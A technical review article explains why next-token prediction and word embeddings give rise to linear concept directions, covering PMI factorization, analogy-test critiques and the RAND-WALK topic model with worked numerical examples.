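# Why next-token prediction and word embeddings yield linear concept representations

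## What a concept direction is and how the vectors are trained

Language models and the older word-embedding models turn words into vectors, which are lists of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, and do all further computation on those vectors. A human concept such as gender, tense or the language of a text often corresponds to a single direction in the vector space. For example, the direction from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the direction from "man" to "woman". The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that models represent high-level concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

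In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) trained a recurrent neural network, which reads text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward, to predict the next word in 320 million words of broadcast news. They then examined the vectors the network had learned for its input words. The vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", was very close to the vector for "queen". Grammatical relations showed the same pattern, with "apple" minus "apples" roughly equal to "car" minus "cars". To measure the effect, they wrote 8,000 grammatical questions of the form "see is to saw as return is to what?" They answered each one by adding and subtracting the vectors in the same way, then choosing the word whose vector made the smallest angle with the result. Their largest vectors gave the right answer 39.6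 percent of the time, compared with a small fraction of one percent for guessing. Latent semantic analysis, an older method that compresses a table of word counts, reached 16.5 percent at best on the same text.

This needs explaining because the network was trained only to give high probability to the words that came next. Its designers supplied no information about grammar or meaning, and the training objective has no term for how the vectors should lie relative to one another. It is far from obvious that good prediction requires the step from male to female to be the same for monarchs as for other people.

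In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) considered whether the linear structure of their word vectors came from the simplicity of their model. They noted that vectors from highly non-linear recurrent networks also get better at analogies as the training data grows, and inferred that non-linear models tend to learn linear structure too. This inference does not explain why they do.

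### Word vectors and co-occurrence

A word vector is the one fixed vector that a word-embedding model learns for a word. Skip-gram, the simple model just mentioned, is the best-known example. It moves a window along the text, covering a few words on either side of a centre word, and adjusts its vectors to predict the neighbours from the centre word. Two words co-occur when they fall within the same window. Each word w has an input vector v(w), used when w is the centre word, and an output vector v′(w), used when w is the neighbour to predict. To score a pair, the model takes the inner product of the centre word's input vector and the neighbour's output vector, multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results.

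Turning these scores into exact probabilities requires summing over the whole vocabulary for every pair, which is slow when the vocabulary has hundreds of thousands of words or more. Mikolov and colleagues therefore introduced a faster method called negative sampling. For every real pair of neighbours, training also draws a few random words, and the model learns to distinguish the real neighbour from the random ones. It estimates the probability that a pair of words w and c is real as 1/(1 + exp(−v(w)·v′(c))), so a large inner product means the words are probably neighbours. Vectors of 300 numbers, trained this way on a billion words of news, correctly answered 61 percent of a mixed set of grammatical and factual analogies, including that Madrid minus Spain plus France gives Paris. The search for each answer excluded the words in the question, which made the test easier.

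All that such a model can learn about a pair of words comes from how often they co-occur. Raw counts are a poor guide to association, since "the" turns up next to nearly everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the observed count with the count that chance would produce:

PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ] = log [ #(w, c) · N / (#(w) · #(c)) ]

Here #(w, c) is the number of times the pair occurs, #(w) is the number of pairs with w as the word, #(c) is the number with c as the context, and N is the total number of pairs. Suppose a small corpus yields 1,000,000 pairs, with "king" as the word in 1,000 of them and "throne" as the context in 500. If the two were independent, they would occur together 1,000 × 500 / 1,000,000 = 0.5 times. If they occur together 20 times, that is 40 times the chance rate, so PMI = log 40 ≈ 3.7 with natural logarithms. PMI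 is zero for a pair that occurs exactly as often as expected by chance, and minus infinity for a pair that never occurs, which practical methods have to work around. In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, Levy and Goldberg proved that negative sampling, if the vectors have enough dimensions, makes the inner product of each pair's vectors equal to the pair's PMI minus a constant.

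### Next-token prediction

A language model predicts what comes next from all the text so far. Its units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Call the text so far x and a candidate next token y. The model computes one vector from the text, the context embedding f(x), and stores one vector for each token in its output layer, the unembedding g(y). The inner product f(x)·g(y) is the token's score. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

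p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), where the sum runs over all tokens y′

If the vocabulary has three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy loss for a single prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is 0.41 if the first token came next and 2.41 if the third did. In the second case, the update to the model raises the third token's score relative to the others. The whole objective of basic language-model training is to lower the average of this loss over a large corpus, and the loss depends on the vectors only through their inner products.

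Skip-gram fits the same formula. If the context x is a single word, f(x) is that word's input vector, and g(y) is the neighbour's output vector, then the softmax above is the probability that skip-gram starts from before any shortcut. The recurrent network of 2013 also fits, with its running summary of the sentence as f(x). Because all these models score a word by an inner product, a theory of word vectors can be applied to language models with few formal changes. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) do this explicitly in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* and present part of their result as an extension of the earlier work on word embeddings.

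In skip-gram, f is a lookup table, so training can change one word's vector without changing another's. A language model instead computes f(x) with a network that all contexts share. Jiang and colleagues leave this network out of their analysis and let f assign a separate vector to each combination of concept values that a context can fix. Their conclusion that linear structure does not depend on the architecture therefore rests partly on having left the architecture out. The softmax formula also applies only indirectly to the oldest evidence, the king and queen vectors of 2013. Those vectors came from the input side of the recurrent network, which the formula constrains only through the layers between input and output.

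### What a transformer adds

Most current large language models are transformers. Like a word-embedding model, a transformer starts by looking up a fixed vector for each token. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each position, every layer computes an update from the current vectors at that position and earlier ones, and adds it to the position's vector. This running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer and a final rescaling, the vector at the last position is f(x).

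The intermediate vectors and other internal quantities that the layers compute are called activations. Unlike a word vector, an activation depends on context. The token "bank" starts from the same vector in "the river bank" and "the investment bank", but after a few layers its vectors differ because the layers have added information from the preceding words. A concept direction in a middle layer is therefore a pattern in vectors that the network computes for each text, rather than in a stored table of word vectors.

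Softmax acts only on f(x), the last layer's output. Lee and colleagues stress that theories starting from the formula for p(y|x) therefore cover only the last layer, while many experiments find the clearest concept directions well before it.

### Three senses of "linear"

"Linear" has several meanings in this literature, which Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) sorted into three groups in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*.

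The first sense of linearity is parallel differences. A counterfactual pair is two words or contexts that differ in only one concept, such as "king" and "queen", and its difference vector is one item's vector minus the other's. A concept is linear in this sense if the difference vectors of all its pairs point the same way. That is, there is one unit vector u such that g(y₁) − g(y₀) = αu for every pair (y₀, y₁), where α is positive and may vary between pairs. This condition is weaker than the 2013 observation, in which the differences also have the same length. In real models the condition holds only approximately. Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the output layer of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, by comparing each difference vector with the average difference vector of the concept's other pairs. For 26 concepts, the differences agreed much better than those of random word pairs.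 The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts.

The second sense is linear readability, which means that a linear probe can read the concept from a model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to activations from examples whose concept value they know. A linear probe computes w·h + b from an activation h, with weights w and a constant b, and uses the result to predict the concept's value. Researchers keep probes this simple partly because a flexible one could learn the task by itself and so reveal little about the model. A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how they define the concept. Lee and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black disc" and "white disc" were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time, but probes for "my disc" and "your disc" reached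 99 percent. A probe can also detect features that correlate with the concept. For example, if French texts in the sample were mostly about men, a probe for French could partly be detecting gender.

The third sense is steerability. A concept is steerable if adding a fixed vector to the activation changes that concept in the model's output without changing others. For example, adding the vector might make the model continue "Long live the" with "queen" instead of "king".

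These properties can come apart even in two dimensions. Place six words in a plane as follows.

| Pair | Male word | Female word | Difference vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| man, woman | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| king, queen | (−1, 3) | (1, 1) | (2, −2) |
| actor, actress | (−1, 1) | (1, 3) | (2, 2) |

A probe on the first coordinate classifies gender without error, since that coordinate is negative for every male word and positive for every female one. Yet the difference vectors are not parallel, and those for king and actor are perpendicular. The analogy therefore fails, because king minus man plus woman is (1, 3), which is the vector for "actress" rather than "queen".

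An analogy can also work when the concept is not linearly separable. If man, woman, king and queen lie on a line at 0, 1, 5 and 6, then woman minus man and queen minus king both equal 1 and the analogy works perfectly, but no threshold separates the men at 0 and 5 from the women at 1 and 6. Steerability depends on the rest of the network. If the later layers used only the second coordinate of the plane above, gender would still be perfectly readable from the first, but adding (2, 0) to an activation would not change the output. Lee and colleagues likewise distinguish the formation of a representation from its use.

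A probe and a steering vector are also different kinds of mathematical object, although a computer stores both as lists of the same length. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows this by changing the coordinates. If we double the first coordinate of every activation, a steering step of (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), while probe weights of (1, 1) must become (0.5, 1) to give the same readings. The two vectors were identical but now point in different directions, although the activations carry the same information. Treating a probe's direction as the direction in which to steer therefore requires a further assumption about which coordinates, or which measure of angle, are right.

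A proof that concepts are linear in one sense thus does not show that they are linear in the other two. Evaluating an explanation of concept directions therefore means checking first which senses it establishes and then which layers it covers, because a result about word vectors or about f(x) does not by itself extend to the layers in between.

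## 2014–2019: word vectors as factors of co-occurrence statistics

The earliest explanations of the king and queen pattern start from the values that training makes the word vectors fit. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that these are shifted PMI values for skip-gram with negative sampling, and most later accounts of word analogies build on their formula.

### What negative sampling fits

Take a centre word w and a neighbour c, and let x = v(w)·v′(c) be their inner product. The pair turns up in training #(w, c) times as a real pair. With k random words drawn for each of the #(w) real pairs centred on w, and a fraction #(c)/N of those draws being c, it also turns up k·#(w)·#(c)/N times on average as a fake one. Write σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) for the model's probability that the pair is real. The part of the training objective that depends on x is then

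ℓ(x) = #(w, c)·log σ(x) + k·(#(w)·#(c)/N)·log σ(−x)

The real appearances push x up and the fake ones push it down. The two forces balance where the gradient is zero:

#(w, c)·σ(−x) − k·(#(w)·#(c)/N)·σ(x) = 0

Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = exp(x), this gives exp(x) = #(w, c)·N/(k·#(w)·#(c)), and taking logarithms gives

v(w)·v′(c) = PMI(w, c) − log k

In the small corpus used earlier to illustrate PMI, "king" and "throne" occurred together 20 times, compared with 0.5 times expected by chance. With k = 5, training also presents the pair as a fake 2.5 times on average. The best value of x is log(20/2.5) = log 8 ≈ 2.08, which is the PMI of 3.69 minus log 5 ≈ 1.61. At that value, the model assigns a probability of 8/9 to the pair being real, which matches the share of the pair's 22.5 appearances that are real.

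The target values form a table with one row per word and one column per context word. Training approximates this large table as the product of two thin ones, one holding the word vectors and the other the context vectors. This is the "matrix factorization" in the title of Levy and Goldberg's paper.

The derivation assumes that training can set each inner product independently, which requires a great many dimensions. Levy and Goldberg trained on an English Wikipedia corpus with a vocabulary of 189,533 words, so their table has about 36 billion entries. With vectors of 1,000 numbers, training can adjust about 380 million values, or one for every 95 entries. The formula also assumes that fake neighbours are drawn in proportion to their frequency in the text, whereas the original software raises the counts to the power 3/4 before drawing. This mainly changes the p(c) inside the PMI. Pairs that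 never occur are a worse problem, because their PMI is minus infinity.

When the vectors have too few dimensions to fit every word pair exactly, training gives more weight to errors on frequent pairs than to errors on rare ones. Levy and Goldberg found that with k = 1, the objective deviated from its theoretical optimum by 31.4 percent at 100 dimensions, 29.4 percent at 500 and 7.4 percent at 1,000.

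The rows of the shifted PMI table, with every negative entry set to zero, can also serve as word vectors without any training. These rows answered 65.5 percent of a mixed set of analogies, while the best trained vectors answered 61.9 percent. So the linear structure is already present in the counts, and a neural network is not needed to produce it. On purely grammatical analogies, however, the trained vectors answered 62.7 percent and the table rows only 46.6 percent. The rows came within 0.0001 percent of the optimum of the training objective, so a closer fit to the PMI table does not by itself give better analogies.

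### From matching ratios to parallel differences

Subtracting the row of "queen" from the row of "king" removes both the constant log k and the overall frequency of the context word:

(v(king) − v(queen))·v′(c) = PMI(king, c) − PMI(queen, c) = log [ p(c|king) / p(c|queen) ]

Here p(c|king) is the probability that a randomly chosen neighbour of "king" is the word c. Suppose that the ratio on the right is the same for "man" and "woman", and that this holds for every context word c in the vocabulary:

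p(c|king) / p(c|queen) = p(c|man) / p(c|woman)

Under this ratio condition, the vector (v(king) − v(queen)) − (v(man) − v(woman)) has an inner product of zero with every context vector. If the context vectors span the space, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so the two differences are equal. Conversely, equal differences imply matching ratios.

The first sense of linearity requires only that the difference vectors be parallel, not equal. If the log-ratios for "king" and "queen" are α times those for "man" and "woman" at every context word, the same steps show that the difference vector for "king" and "queen" is α times the one for "man" and "woman". Neither version of the argument establishes linear readability or steerability.

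Pennington, Socher and Manning built GloVe, a 2014 alternative to skip-gram, around ratios of co-occurrence probabilities. GloVe fits v(w)·v′(c) + b(w) + b(c) to the logarithm of the co-occurrence count, where b(w) and b(c) are adjustable biases. If each bias equals the logarithm of its word's frequency, the inner product is again the PMI plus a constant, but training doesn't guarantee this. Pennington and colleagues conjectured that a linear analogy holds when the ratios match. In *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018), Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst noted that the conjecture had been widely repeated without a derivation or empirical support, and they proved it for skip-gram vectors that reproduce the PMI table exactly.

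A made-up corpus illustrates the condition. Out of every 10,000 neighbours of an average word, 100 are "he", 100 are "she" and 2 are "throne". The table gives the corresponding counts for four words. The last column gives each word's PMI with the three context words, using base-2 logarithms so that the entries are whole numbers.

| Word | he | she | throne | PMI row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 200 | 50 | 32 | (1, −1, 4) |
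| queen | 50 | 200 | 32 | (−1, 1, 4) |
| man | 400 | 100 | 2 | (2, 0, 0) |
| woman | 100 | 400 | 2 | (0, 2, 0) |

The ratio of co-occurrence probabilities for "king" and "queen" is 4 with "he", 1/4 with "she" and 1 with "throne", and the ratios for "man" and "woman" are the same. If k = 1 and each context word's vector is its own coordinate axis, the word vectors are the PMI rows. With base-2 logarithms, king minus queen and man minus woman are then both (2, −2, 0), so king minus man plus woman is (−1, 1, 4), the vector for "queen".

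Now suppose that "throne" appears only 8 times near "queen" instead of 32, perhaps because the corpus has many articles about the rock band. The vector for "queen" becomes (−1, 1, 2), and king minus queen becomes (2, −2, 2), which is 35 degrees from man minus woman. King minus man plus woman still gives (−1, 1, 4), so it misses "queen" by (0, 0, 2). The 2 is the base-2 logarithm of 4, the factor by which the ratio for "throne" is off. An analogy test would still count the answer as correct, because the test is only whether "queen" is the word at the smallest angle to the result. The cosine of the angle is 0.96 for "queen", 0.78 for "king" and 0.24 for "woman".

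### Paraphrase as a source of the ratios

The ratio condition must hold for every context word in the vocabulary, and nothing so far explains why a relation in meaning would make it hold. In 2017, Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney proposed paraphrase as the explanation. They defined a word as a paraphrase of a set of words if the text around it has the same distribution as the text around the whole set. They then derived the paraphrase's vector as the sum of the set's vectors, but only by assuming that all words are equally frequent, when real word frequencies are extremely unequal.

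Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, dropped that assumption and kept track of every error instead. Their starting point is an identity for two words a and b that occur together, which Allen (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, writes as

PMI({a, b}, c) = PMI(a, c) + PMI(b, c) + Δ(c)

The left side measures how much more often c appears near both a and b than it would by chance. Δ(c) measures how strongly a and b depend on each other. It equals log [p({a, b}|c)/(p(a|c)p(b|c))] − log [p({a, b})/(p(a)p(b))], so it is zero if a and b occur independently, both in general and near c.

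The analogy comes from subtracting the identity for {queen, man} from the identity for {king, woman}. For king minus man plus woman to equal queen, the two sets must paraphrase each other, meaning that the words found near "king" and "woman" together have the same distribution as the words found near "queen" and "man" together. The dependence terms of the two sets must also match. The constant log k appears twice on each side and cancels. *What the Vec?* (2018) places analogy in a hierarchy where similarity compares one word with another, paraphrase compares a word with a set, and analogy compares one pair of words with another pair.

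The theorem improves on the bare ratio condition by dividing the error into named parts, each with a meaning, but it does not establish that the errors are small for real analogies. Allen and Hospedales define "man is to king as woman is to queen" through shared changes of context, and they show that this definition reduces to the paraphrase between {king, woman} and {queen, man}. Whether the analogies people recognise satisfy the definition depends on the text.

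Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, examined that question in a corpus of 100 million characters from Wikipedia. For a large collection of standard analogies, only 16 percent of the word sets that the theory requires, such as {king, woman}, occurred together within a five-word window. For each set that did occur, they ranked all 100 million pairs of the 10,000 most frequent words by how closely they paraphrased it. If close paraphrase explained why the analogies work, the set's supposed partner should have ranked near the top, but its average rank was between 727,000 and 52 million, depending on the relation.

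In the theory's defence, Allen and Hospedales assume a corpus large enough for all these probabilities to be positive, and with so little text the estimates for triples of words are poor. But Fournier and Dunbar trained skip-gram vectors on the same text with the same window, and those vectors solved analogies about as well as usual. Skip-gram is trained only on pairs of words, so it is hard to believe that the distribution of words around {king, woman} produces the effect. This objection does not apply to the ratio condition, which needs only pair counts.

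### A condition on the four words themselves

Ethayarajh and colleagues also looked for a test that uses mainly the words inside the analogy. They defined the co-occurrence shifted PMI of two words as

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y) = log [ p(x|y)·p(y|x) ]

This is high when each word is a common neighbour of the other. Its connection with analogies comes from geometry. Four words in an exact analogy form a parallelogram, and opposite sides of a parallelogram have equal lengths. Suppose that every context vector is a scaled copy of the corresponding word vector, v′(w) = λv(w) with λ positive, and that a neighbour of any word is that same word again with a fixed probability ρ. If the vectors reproduce the PMI table exactly, then

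λ·|v(x) − v(y)|² = PMI(x, x) + PMI(y, y) − 2·PMI(x, y) = 2 log ρ − csPMI(x, y)

Distances between word vectors therefore depend on csPMI alone. In an exact analogy, csPMI must be the same for "king" and "queen" as for "man" and "woman", and the same for "king" and "man" as for "queen" and "woman".

Allen and Hospedales pointed out that in more than two dimensions, four points with equal opposite sides need not form a parallelogram. A revised version of the paper adds the requirement that the four words lie in one plane, but this still does not guarantee a parallelogram. If "man" is at (0, 0), "woman" at (1, 1), "king" at (3, 1) and "queen" at (4, 0), opposite sides are equal, but woman minus man is (1, 1) and queen minus king is (1, −1), which are perpendicular. Equal csPMI is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an exact analogy. The assumption about context vectors is also strong.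 Allen and Hospedales note that identical word and context vectors would require the PMI table to be positive semi-definite, which tables from typical corpora are not, and scaling the vectors by a positive number does not remove this requirement.

This account adds a prediction about which analogies should work. If a relation holds as a linear analogy, csPMI should vary little across its word pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues checked this on the 14 relations of the standard test set, using Wikipedia. The accuracy of vector arithmetic fell as the variance of csPMI rose, with a correlation of −0.70. The variance was 0.35 and the accuracy 95.4 percent for common countries and their capitals, compared with 4.0 and 9.2 percent for countries and their currencies.

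Frequency could account for part of this correlation. The typical country-capital pair in that comparison co-occurred more than 3,400 times and the typical country-currency pair only 19 times, and rare pairs have noisier statistics and worse vectors. Some relations with similar frequencies support the theory. Singular and plural nouns co-occurred about as often as verbs and their present participles (medians of 342.5 and 334), yet the nouns had lower variance (0.59 against 2.97) and higher accuracy (87.7 percent against 66.3). Past tenses do not fit the theory as well, since their variance was fairly low at 1.02 but their accuracy was only 65.1 percent. For randomly chosen word pairs, the correlation between csPMI and squared distance has a magnitude of about 0.5, so csPMI accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in squared distance.

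### How well the regularity holds

All these theories explain equal or parallel differences. The evidence for such differences comes largely from analogy tests, and the results depend a good deal on the test. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe vectors scored 75 percent on the original analogy questions but below 30 percent on the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) introduced BATS in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* to find out which relations the method can handle.

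The more damaging criticism concerns the rule that the answer may not be one of the words in the question. When Linzen (2016) removed this rule in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the nearest word was the starting word ("king" in "man is to woman as king is to what?") in 93 percent of cases, and the word in the position of "woman" in another 5 percent. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, repeated the experiment with widely used vectors trained on Google News. Accuracy on the original test set fell from 74 to 21 percent when the program could return the input words. With a scoring rule that multiplies similarities instead of adding them, accuracy fell from 75 to 47 percent.

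The rule against answering with a word from the question has also distorted claims about bias. Researchers often cited "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" as evidence of prejudice in word vectors, but Nissim and colleagues observed that the standard program cannot answer "doctor", because that word is in the question. The rule can also lower scores on BATS, which includes relations such as thing and colour, where the correct answer may already be in the question.

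Linzen then tested the method without the difference vector. Returning the nearest neighbour of the starting word solved 70 percent of the plural questions, since "bananas" is close to "banana" regardless of direction. Even subtracting the difference instead of adding it solved 45 percent of them. Reversing the questions should not affect accuracy if the differences are constant, but for common capitals it cut accuracy from 90 percent to 53. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, likewise found that the method depends on how similar the words already are, and they rejected "linguistic regularities" as a model of how vectors encode relations. Schluter (2018), in *The Word Analogy Testing Caveat*, questioned the practice of reducing hundreds of dimensions to two or three and treating the parallelograms in the resulting plot as evidence.

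Some relations cannot have constant differences. A state has many cities, and if Illinois minus Chicago equaled Illinois minus Springfield, then Chicago and Springfield would have the same vector. In Linzen's test, reversing the questions about American cities and their states cut accuracy from 69 percent to 17 percent. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, compared the parallelogram model with human judgments of how similar two relations are. They also found that the model captured some relations better than others, and they traced deeper failures to the geometry of vector spaces.

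Several findings support a weaker form of the regularity. In Linzen's main experiment, the full method reached 60 percent accuracy overall, 36 points more than choosing the nearest neighbour of the starting word and 29 points more than a baseline that leaves out only the subtracted word. The difference vector therefore helps, especially where the baselines do poorly, as with superlatives. Fournier and Dunbar cite an earlier study they did with Emmanuel Dupoux, which compared the directions of the difference vectors instead of using the analogy test. The differences were more nearly parallel for word pairs with the same relation than for mismatched pairs, although the angles were generally closer to a right angle than to zero.

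This fits with Linzen's 93 percent. If two differences have the same length and the angle between them is more than 60 degrees, adding one in place of the other lands closer to the starting word than to the correct answer. Each difference can still contain a shared direction, mixed with a larger part specific to the individual words. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, identified this sensitivity to individual words as the method's main weakness and improved their results by averaging over many word pairs. The ACL's *Bigger analogy test set (State of the art)* page reports that methods using a whole set of pairs do considerably better than those using one pair, so a low score on single pairs understates what the vectors encode.

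The evidence thus supports a shared direction for many relations. It does not support the exact parallelogram that the proofs deliver under ideal conditions.

### The assumed ratios and the missing dimensions

With exact factorization, parallel differences between word vectors are equivalent to matching co-occurrence ratios. The proofs therefore leave open why, in actual text, the log-ratios for "king" and "queen" should agree with those for "man" and "woman" across tens of thousands of context words. Some will not agree. For example, "bee" is far more common near "queen" than near "king", with no comparable difference between "woman" and "man". A theory must explain why such exceptions do not outweigh the common pattern. The random-walk model of 2015 was an attempt to derive the PMI values, and with them the pattern, from an account of how text is produced.

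Real vectors also have only hundreds of dimensions, while the exact result may need as many as there are words. If the differences are equal in the full PMI table, they stay equal under any linear compression of its rows. Allen and Hospedales note that least-squares factorization compresses the rows linearly. Skip-gram's compression is not linear, and they assume without proof that it is close enough. Fournier and Dunbar checked this assumption by comparing trained vectors with a linear projection of the PMI rows. The correlation averaged 0.64 over the 10,000 most frequent words and was 0.83 for "king".

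Compressed vectors sometimes do better than the full table, so a theory has to explain more than how compression preserves existing structure. Ethayarajh and colleagues cite a finding that reducing the number of dimensions improves analogy accuracy up to a point, and they suggest that the added error hides accidental analogies between rare words. But in Levy and Goldberg's grammatical test, an unweighted compression of the PMI table to 1,000 dimensions scored 44.8 percent, slightly below the 46.6 percent of the uncompressed rows, while skip-gram with the same number of dimensions scored 62.7 percent. They conjectured that skip-gram did better because it gives more weight to frequent pairs. None of the theories of this period derives which parts of the table a small number of dimensions will keep, or why those parts should carry the shared directions. The spectral analyses of 2025 and 2026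 start from that problem.

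## 2015–2018: text as a random walk through topics

Levy and Goldberg showed which inner products optimize the skip-gram objective, but their argument requires very many dimensions and starts from the PMI table without explaining it. *RAND-WALK* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2015) starts instead with a simple probabilistic model of text. The model implies that vectors of a few hundred dimensions should roughly reproduce the PMI values, and this small number of dimensions helps explain why analogies work.

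### The model

At each point in a text, the model has a discourse vector c, which lies on the unit sphere in d dimensions and represents what the text is currently about. Every word w has a fixed vector v(w) in the same space. The next word is w with probability

p(w|c) = exp(v(w)·c) / Z(c), where Z(c) = Σ exp(v(w′)·c) over all words w′

A word is therefore likely when its vector points in roughly the same direction as the topic vector c. If c lies near the vectors for "goal" and "striker", the model mostly produces football words. After each word, c takes a very small random step. It hardly moves within a window of ten words, so neighbouring words come from nearly the same topic, but over a long text c spends equal time in all parts of the sphere. Occasional large jumps, such as at the start of a new article, don't matter because they affect few pairs of neighbouring words.

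The model also assumes that the word vectors, as a group, have no preferred direction, a property called isotropy. Formally, each word vector is a random draw from a spherical Gaussian, multiplied by a random factor that varies its length. The lengths have to vary because word frequencies do. Isotropy also requires far more words than dimensions, so the theory assumes a small dimension d.

### From topics to PMI

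Suppose that the model produces two adjacent words, w at discourse vector c and w′ at the next discourse vector c′. The probability of the pair is an average E over all positions of the walk:

p(w, w′) = E[ exp(v(w)·c)/Z(c) × exp(v(w′)·c′)/Z(c′) ]

The normalizing sums Z(c) and Z(c′) make this average hard to compute. Z(c) has one term for each of the n words in the vocabulary. Since the word vectors have no preferred direction, its expected value depends only on the length of c, which is always 1. With many words, the actual sum stays close to the expected one. Arora and colleagues prove that for all but a tiny fraction of discourse vectors, Z(c) differs from a constant Z by a relative error of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. Both sums can then be replaced by Z and moved outside the average.

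Because c′ is almost equal to c, the two exponentials merge into one:

p(w, w′) ≈ (1/Z²) · E[ exp((v(w) + v(w′))·c) ]

The inner product of a fixed vector u with a random point on the sphere is approximately Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance |u|²/d. For a Gaussian variable X with mean 0 and variance σ², the average of exp(X) is exp(σ²/2). Setting u = v(w) + v(w′) gives the first formula below, and the same steps for a single word give the second:

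log p(w, w′) ≈ |v(w) + v(w′)|²/(2d) − 2 log Z

log p(w) ≈ |v(w)|²/(2d) − log Z

When these values go into the definition of PMI, the constants cancel, and so do the squared lengths of the two separate vectors, which leaves

PMI(w, w′) ≈ v(w)·v(w′)/d

For example, suppose two words have 300-dimensional vectors, each with a squared length of 1,200, at an angle of 60 degrees. Their inner product is 600. Dividing by the number of dimensions gives a PMI of 2, so the words occur together e² ≈ 7.4 times as often as they would by chance. For windows of more than two words, the formula has an additional constant that depends on the window size.

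| Assumption | What it makes possible | What would happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| A word's probability is exponential in v(w)·c | The vectors of the two words add up in one exponent | The length of v(w) + v(w′) would play no special role |
| Word vectors have no preferred direction | Z(c) is nearly constant | Every topic would bring its own normalizing sum into the average |
| The discourse vector moves slowly | c can stand in for c′ | The result would depend on how c and c′ are related |
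| The discourse vector covers the sphere evenly | Only lengths and angles matter | PMI would give some directions more weight than others |

Expanding the squared length in the formula for log p(w, w′) also gives the form that GloVe fits, with each word's bias determined by the squared length of its vector. GloVe's designers had arrived at these biases by trial and error.

The approximation is much better for log p(w, w′) than for PMI, because most of the large terms cancel in PMI while the error remains. On Wikipedia, Arora and colleagues measured an average weighted error of 5 percent when fitting the pair formula and 17 percent when fitting PMI. The model also gives each word only one vector, whether it is the centre word or the neighbour. Typical PMI tables are not positive semi-definite, so the error term also has to include the mismatch that Allen and Hospedales noted in the csPMI account.

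### Why fewer dimensions can give better analogies

Arora and colleagues argue that the low dimensionality of word vectors prevents most of the damage that errors of this size would be expected to do to analogies. Analogies are vulnerable because comparing king − man + woman with a candidate answer involves six inner products, and the best candidate usually beats the second best by only a small margin.

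They assume the ratio condition for analogies, but only approximately. For "king" and "queen", taking logarithms and using the PMI formula gives, for every word w in the vocabulary,

v(w)·(v(king) − v(queen))/d = r(w) + noise(w)

Here r(w) is the log-ratio that all male–female pairs share at the word w. The noise combines what is specific to "king" and "queen" with the error of the PMI formula. There is one equation for each of the n words, but the difference vector has only d unknown coordinates. Solving for it is an ordinary regression problem, in which many noisy measurements together give a good estimate.

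Only the part of the noise that some d-dimensional vector can reproduce affects the solution. If the noise is unrelated to how the word vectors are arranged, that part contains about d/n of its squared length. The relative error is therefore multiplied by about √(d/n). With d = 300 dimensions and n = 68,430 words, this is 0.066, a fifteenfold reduction, apart from constants. The difference vector for "king" and "queen" then equals a direction shared by all word pairs in the relation, plus a reduced noise vector. This is the first sense of linearity, parallel differences, and it applies only to word vectors.

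Arora and colleagues argue that embeddings with fewer dimensions do better on analogies because they leave more equations per unknown. They reject the usual explanation that smaller models generalize better. The models aren't trained to solve analogies, so there is no general reason to expect a smaller one to be better at them.

The argument depends on two main conditions. The word vectors must spread reasonably far in every direction, or the regression amplifies noise in the directions where they vary little. The noise must also be unrelated to how the vocabulary is arranged, because the regression removes only scattered errors. This second condition is doubtful for the most obvious exceptions. If "bee" is far more common near "queen" than near "king", then "hive" and "honey" presumably are too. These words have nearby vectors, so a single insect direction can reproduce the whole deviation,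 which then remains in the difference vector. Arora and colleagues' experiments test the first condition directly but not the second.

Reducing the dimensions does not always help in practice, as Levy and Goldberg's grammatical test showed. The model derives the PMI formula from an account of how text is generated, but the ratio condition is still an assumption.

### Checks on Wikipedia

Arora and colleagues tested the model with vectors they trained on about 3 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. To see whether the normalizing sum Z(c) is constant, they computed it for 1,000 random directions. Most values fell between 0.9 and 1.1 times the mean. They found similar concentration in vectors from other methods, especially GloVe and CBOW, a relative of skip-gram that predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors.

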